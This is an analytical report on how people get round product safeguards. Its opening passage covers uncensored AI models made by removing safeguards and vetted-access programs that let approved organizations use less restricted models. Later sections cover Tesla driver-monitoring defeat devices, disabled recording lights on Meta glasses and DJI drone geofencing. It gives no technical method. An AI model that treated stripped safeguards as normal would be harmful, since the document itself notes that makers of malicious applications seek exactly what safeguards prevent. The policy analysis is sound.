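There seems to be no representative survey of people who use uncensored models, so the evidence is what makers, users and sellers choose to say. In a 2023 essay, Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin family of uncensored models, gave several reasons for having such models. A novelist may need characters who do terrible things, a person may be curious about a dangerous subject without meaning to act on it, and different cultures and political groups want different answers. Hartford also argued that software on your own computer should do what you ask, and many truck owners say something similar about their trucks.

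Over-blocking helped advertise these models. When Ollama promoted an uncensored Llama 2 in 2023, one of its examples was that the official version wouldn't explain how to make "dangerously spicy" mayonnaise.

People also remove safeguards for reasons that have little to do with mistaken refusals. Most of the websites that Lin and colleagues found running on models without safeguards offered erotic role-play, which many companies block on purpose. Some people mainly want a model that runs at home and keeps their conversations private. Security researchers use models without safeguards for legitimate work. Makers of malicious applications, however, want what the safeguards are meant to prevent, and no lawful route should be open to them.

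### Approved access

AI companies have begun to offer the professionals among these users a way around the safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced Anthropic's release of one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, also accepts individuals who verify their identity.

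California approves a part that anyone may then buy, whereas Anthropic approves the customer, because the same answer about a software flaw can help somebody repair a network or break into it. Checking customers is more work and more intrusive than approving parts, but it is much better than a "for competition only" label, which relies on the buyer's word. Anthropic can also monitor how approved customers use the model and withdraw their access, which a parts maker cannot do after a sale. However, approval gives thieves a reason to steal an account, as they stole the keys of Microsoft's customers.

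Approved access probably lowers demand for uncensored models among security firms and laboratories, if only because it gives them a far more capable model than any they could download. It is unlikely to lower demand among most other users. Hobbyists without an employer may not qualify, people who want privacy will not want to submit an application, and there is no program for novelists or people looking for erotic role-play.

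The diesel record gives little reason to expect more. EPA accepts California's executive orders nationwide, so drivers in North Dakota can buy the same approved parts as drivers in California. EPA estimates that tampering is far more common in North Dakota, and the supply of approved parts can't explain that difference. All the owners of those 550,000 pickups could have modified their trucks lawfully, but most wanted something that lawful modification couldn't give them. The lawful option may still have kept other owners from deleting their emissions controls, but nobody has counted them.

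AI companies could find this out more easily than EPA can. Anthropic already asks organizations to apply for Mythos. It could ask on the same form whether their staff use altered models, then ask again a year later.

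## A worked case: driver monitoring, recording lights and drone limits

Anthropic can withdraw access to Mythos because the model runs on the company's computers. Makers of cars, camera glasses and drones hand the whole product to the customer, as truck makers do. But most of these products stay connected to the maker after the sale, so the maker can switch off a feature when an owner tampers with it, which nobody could do to a pickup with its emissions controls deleted.

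Driver monitoring is the best-documented safeguard of this kind. Tesla sells two main forms of assisted driving. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and handles intersections. Both require the driver to be ready to take over at any moment, so the car checks for hands on the wheel and uses a cabin camera to check the driver's eyes. Many owners call the reminders to pay attention "nags".

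### What driver monitoring does, and which rule requires it

In *财经调查丨法规明禁却隐蔽销售 “智驾神器”变“致命陷阱”* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, testers at a police research institute took their hands off the wheel on a closed road. After 20 seconds the car prompted the driver to hold the wheel, then sounded an alarm, and finally withdrew the driver assistance. The testers repeated the drive with several devices that make a car register hands on the wheel, and the car did none of this. With the driver ignoring the road, it ran a red light, and the testers warned that it could hit a barrier. Some drivers who fit such a device probably still watch the road, but the test could not show how many.

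US law gave this safeguard little protection when sellers began offering ways to defeat it. Federal law forbids dealers and repair shops to disable equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard, but in 2018 no standard required cars to check the driver's attention. A ban copied from the Clean Air Act would have had the same gap, because that act's ban covers only controls that a rule requires. Most European countries apply a United Nations regulation that requires cars that steer themselves within a lane to warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel.

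American regulators later took a firmer position. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot's checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla's software fix strengthened the warnings and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

### How many cars, and how it shows

Nobody has published a count of cars with silenced driver monitoring. CCTV's reporter joined three online groups devoted to hands-free driving, the smallest with over 100 members and the largest with 500. These groups show that there is demand, but not how much.

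Teslarati, a Tesla news site, reports a much larger figure for a different kind of tampering. It says over 100,000 owners in China had installed a plug-in device that turns on FSD in countries where regulators have not approved it or have approved it only for certain cars. Unlike the devices CCTV tested, these unlock a feature rather than silence a safeguard. The figure is unsourced, so it is a weak basis even for estimating unlocks.

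Tesla could probably produce better numbers, because its cars record what they detect. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69.3.1 able to detect Autopilot defeat devices*, a group that tracks the company's software found in 2022 that a new version disabled Autopilot when it detected a defeat device. A car can therefore check for tampering continuously, rather than every two years as California's inspectors do, but it detects only the devices Tesla has learned to recognize.

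*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips posted by drivers who sleep, play video games or type on a laptop while the car drives. One boasted of having beaten the eye-tracking camera. Such clips give police a starting point, but they are weak evidence of how common the behavior is, since people post what will attract viewers. Some of these drivers may have found a gap in the monitoring and used no device, and a count of defeat devices would miss them.

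### The 2018 letter and what sellers did next

On 19 June 2018, NHTSA acted against a seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 device that made a Tesla register a hand on the wheel. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Tesla bloggers and YouTubers had promoted it. The maker said it was for "closed track use only", according to Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA*. Sellers of delete kits used much the same disclaimer.

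According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), aftermarket devices count as motor vehicle equipment, which the agency regulates, and this one's primary function was to disable a safety feature. NHTSA therefore sent the company a cease and desist letter, giving it ten days to certify that all US marketing, sales and distribution had ended. *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that the company stopped taking American orders at once but went on selling abroad.

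NHTSA got this result without a laboratory test or a lawsuit, and much faster than EPA settled with sellers of defeat devices. But the result didn't last. Electrek found the company selling a slightly altered version on Amazon as a $229 magnetic phone holder. The company had removed every mention of Autopilot and told customers to use the holder only in a stationary car. Electrek asked NHTSA whether these changes were enough to get around the ban, but had no answer when it published.

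The relabeling would have helped the seller less under the Clean Air Act's test, which depends on whether defeating a control is a principal effect of the product. Calling the device a phone holder doesn't change its effect if it still makes the car register a hand. The difficulty would be accounting for the share of buyers who really used it to hold a phone.

Other sellers have had similar experiences:

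- In 2021 the accessory maker TapTes withdrew a comparable product and said that it would destroy every unit, according to Teslarati's *Third-party Tesla accessory store begins sale of Autopilot steering wheel cheat device*.
- In July 2023 Amazon took down several listings after press reports. Evans (2023), in *Amazon Pulls Steering Wheel Weights Used to Trick Teslas*, notes that sellers often advertised the products as phone holders or as relief for shoulder pain. That same week Carscoops, a car news site, still found such products on sale.
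- By January 2024 online retailers had openly sold plug-in versions for at least a year. These worked only on cars built for the American market, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Safety Defeat Device Only Works On U.S. Market Teslas*.

The last finding matters for design, because it means that Tesla was already selling cars elsewhere that these devices could not fool.

Chinese sellers have gone further in disguising the products. CCTV's reporter found none in ordinary car-parts markets and had to search shopping sites for terms such as "steering wheel decorative ring". The reporter paid 169 yuan, about $24, for an "anti-static decorative sticker", and the shop closed the next day. Sellers reopen under new names and sell the same goods. Repair shops also install a more elaborate version inside the steering wheel. This work can damage the airbag, but the shops disclaim responsibility.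 One seller told the reporter that driving hands-free was against the rules but fine as long as no police officer or camera saw it.

### Punishing drivers

A driver who defeats a car's monitoring system is easier to punish than a truck owner who removes a pickup's emissions controls in a private garage, because dangerous driving happens in public. On 13 September 2025, passers-by in Hangzhou found a car stopped in the middle of the road with a drunk man, surnamed Wang, asleep in the passenger seat. Wang had fitted a device that mimicked a hand on the wheel, switched on driver assistance and changed seats. The car had driven for 20 minutes with nobody behind the wheel. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

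In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case for courts nationwide. *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (Evelyn, 2026) reports the court's view that anyone who turns on assisted driving and deliberately evades its monitoring remains fully liable as the driver. A man in the passenger seat can therefore be guilty of dangerous driving, but the ruling doesn't make the device itself a crime. Wang was also well over the alcohol limit, and a sober driver with the same device and no accident would probably face a much lighter penalty.

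China has also tried to reduce the demand. In August 2025 the government banned carmakers from advertising systems in words that imply full autonomy, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). A driver who believes the car can drive itself has less reason to tolerate reminders.

South Korea punishes the modification, whether or not anyone drove badly. Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) reports that police in Seoul referred 80 people to prosecutors in October 2026 for turning on FSD with unauthorized devices. Some had built the device from free code on a foreign website, and others had bought one abroad. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. Police seized only 21 devices, so they must have had other evidence against many of the suspects. Tom's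 Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* reports that the suspects had exchanged advice on hiding activation logs, so that evidence may have included vehicle records.

These cases are about unlocking FSD, but a law against unapproved vehicle modifications could presumably also cover a device that silences driver monitoring. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a rule required the safeguard. Such a broad law would also require approval for harmless modifications, though, which is workable only if approval is quick.

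### Switching the feature off

In spring 2026 Tesla began acting against owners itself. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* collects reports from Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey. Tesla connected to parked cars remotely, detected the unlocking devices and removed FSD, leaving only basic Autopilot. Some owners in China were permanently banned even though they had paid for the feature. Tesla also told owners that they were fully liable for any accident while using a device and that it might refuse warranty repairs, even for damage the device had not caused.

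Remote suspension has clear advantages over the diesel remedies. It affects devices already installed, whereas EPA's settlements usually left the parts on customers' trucks. It doesn't depend on finding the seller. The owner loses only the feature they misused and can still drive the car, while a derate can strand a trucker. The sanction can also be large, since some Korean owners had paid over $6,000 for FSD. The diesel sellers EPA sued paid an average of about $92 per violation.

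How much a ban deters owners depends on what they would lose. The Korean owners with a $6,000 package had Chinese-built cars on which FSD was not approved, so a ban took away something they could not yet lawfully use. A driver who silences the monitoring on an approved car would lose a feature they use every day. Remote suspension should therefore deter that driver more than it deters the owners Tesla has mostly pursued.

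Electrek accepts that Tesla is entitled to disable the devices, but finds the extent of its control troubling. The company can inspect a car and permanently remove a feature the owner paid for, without consent or warning. Tesla is also both a party to the dispute and its judge. An owner who bought the car second-hand might not know what the previous owner had plugged in. Reports differ on whether the loss is final, because Teslarati quotes a notice saying that some functions might return after a software update. A regulator could make suspension fairer by requiring a clear reason, a chance to appeal and a fixed term for a first offence.

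Electrek also complains of inconsistency. It writes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly shared videos by a promoter who evidently used a device to suppress the reminders. Electrek infers the use of a device mainly from the absence of reminders in the videos. If it is right, Tesla benefited from publicity that depended on the more dangerous of the two kinds of device.

### A lawful way to drive hands-free

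No authority approves devices that silence driver monitoring, and it is hard to see how one could earn approval. Drivers who object to reminders to hold the wheel can lawfully avoid them by using a hands-free system built by the carmaker. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads and uses a camera to check their eyes, so they must still stay awake and watch the road.

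A carmaker can also loosen its own safeguard. OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* (2023) describes a plan to let experienced users turn off the steering-wheel reminder. NHTSA wrote to Tesla about "Elon Mode", a hidden setting that reduced or removed the reminders, and warned that it could make drivers less attentive. When no rule specifies what a safeguard must do, the maker can lawfully weaken it in every car, even though it punishes owners who do the same to their own.

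### Recording lights on camera glasses

Meta's camera glasses have a white light that flashes while the wearer takes a photo or video. It warns the people in front of the lens but, unlike driver monitoring, doesn't benefit the owner.

The light's main legal protection is Meta's terms of service, which forbid wearers to tamper with it. In 2025 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the light for a fee and had customers around the country. By June 2026 people were offering the service on Meta's own Facebook Marketplace for about $100, according to Android Authority. The sellers modify one pair at a time, like a shop that installs delete kits on trucks, so the alteration cannot spread as easily as an uncensored model.

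Fortune (2026) reports that the people harmed included women whom wearers had secretly filmed. Filming strangers in public is generally legal in the United States, so many of these women would have had no claim against the wearer. Most would never learn that the light had been disabled.

Attestation could not detect a covered recording light, but Meta's glasses already blocked recording when something covered it. They did not detect a destroyed light until a mandatory update in July 2026, which turns off the camera in that case, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. In late August, Meta issued another update because people had found a way to record with the light covered, Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*.

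Meta has not said exactly how many people it caught, but it estimates that less than 0.1 percent of all glasses sold have been tampered with, according to *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026). Meta sold 7 million pairs in 2025, so at that rate fewer than 7,000 of them would have been tampered with. EPA's estimate for heavy diesel pickups is 15 percent, about 150 times as high.

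Meta's figure may be too low because it includes only tampering that the glasses detect, and the August update shows that they had been missing some. It may also be too high because it could include honest owners whose light broke when they dropped the glasses. There can't be many of them, since the total is under one pair in 1,000, but wrongly disabling a camera may matter a great deal to its owner. Capelouto reports that blind people use the glasses to have menus read aloud, and that Meta is giving 130,000 pairs to legally blind veterans. Without the camera, the glasses are little more than headphones. Meta could repair the light cheaply and then restore the camera.

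The updates also hurt the sellers' business, since a customer who pays $100 for the alteration may now end up with no camera. Meta removes listings for the service, bans accounts, and says it takes legal action against sellers on its own platforms and elsewhere, according to PPC Land. Meta has an unusual advantage because it owns both the product and one of the main places where people advertised the alteration. EPA had to sue eBay to try to get the same result, and it lost the case.

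Even an intact light protects people only partly. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports critics' objections that some people don't know what the blinking means and others can't see it in daylight. Meta has started an advertising campaign to explain the light. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Meta is testing glasses that would take a photo every few seconds, and that executives have discussed leaving the light off on these glasses. Meta would not comment on prototypes, and the plan may change. If it went ahead, Meta would be disabling cameras on some glasses for lacking a working light while letting others take photos with the light off.

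### Drone flight limits

By contrast, DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, gave up its block on flying in restricted areas. DJI already blocked its drones from flying near major airports when one crashed near the White House in January 2015. Later that year, it introduced a broader system that compared the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas and kept it from entering them (Fortune, 2015). DJI made the update mandatory in the United States and Europe.

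DJI also provided a lawful way around the limits. A pilot with a verified account could unlock some areas, and one with official permission could apply to DJI to unlock the most sensitive ones. Other pilots bought software or parts that removed the limits, and at least one seller was in Russia. Regulators had little to enforce against these sellers, because US law restricted where people could fly but did not require drones to have built-in limits.

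On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning. DJI (2025) explains that its app now shows official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and marks areas that were off limits as "Enhanced Warning Zones", which the drone can enter. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the change covers airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. DJI had begun making the same change in several European countries in January 2024. Newsshooter, a site for camera operators, quotes DJI as saying the system was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That description is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off, but no regulator had asked DJI to enforce the rules.

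Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* illustrates the danger of this change with a collision on 9 January 2025, when a DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles despite a ban on flights there. But the collision happened four days before DJI ended the block, so it is poor evidence against the change. If anything, it shows that the block was unreliable. Hunterbrook quotes a specialist site's explanation that the drone needed a live connection to learn about temporary restrictions. The pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal offence.

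The FAA relies on identifying pilots. Most drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight, a system called Remote ID, and the FAA requires manufacturers to make that broadcast resistant to tampering. The broadcast helps police find a pilot, much as a license plate helps them find a driver. The FAA leaves pilots to decide where to fly, and they can be fined if they break the rules. This approach is reasonable where a broadcast can identify the offender.

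But a warning stops only people who didn't know the rules or who are willing to obey them. A block was better for careless pilots. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* puts DJI's share of the drone market at 70 percent, so one company's decision removed the block for most careless pilots. Comparing airport incursions by DJI drones before and after January 2025, with other makers' drones as a control, would show how much the block had achieved.

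### Five measures for three products

The table rates each measure as tried, feasible (possible, but with no clear example of its use against this kind of tampering) or unlikely.

| Measure | Driver monitoring | Recording light | Drone flight limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller liability | Tried: NHTSA's 2018 letter stopped US orders, then the product returned as a phone holder | Feasible: Meta says it takes legal action, but no reported judgment | Unlikely: no US rule required the block |
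| Platform removal | Tried: Amazon removed listings in 2023, but similar products stayed on sale | Tried: Meta removes Marketplace listings and bans accounts | Unlikely: little left to unlock in the US since 2025 |
| Inspection | Feasible: cars keep logs, but owners can take many devices off | Unlikely: nobody registers or tests glasses | Feasible: Remote ID helps police find a drone, but not an alteration |
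| Remote suspension | Tried: for ignored warnings since 2023, and for FSD unlocks in 2026 | Tried: Meta turned off cameras on altered pairs, probably thousands | Feasible: DJI could restore blocks through its app, but chose warnings |
| Design locks | Tried: cars detect some devices, yet drivers still beat the camera | Tried: two updates in 2026 to close gaps | Tried: DJI blocked flights for years, then stopped in the US in 2025 |
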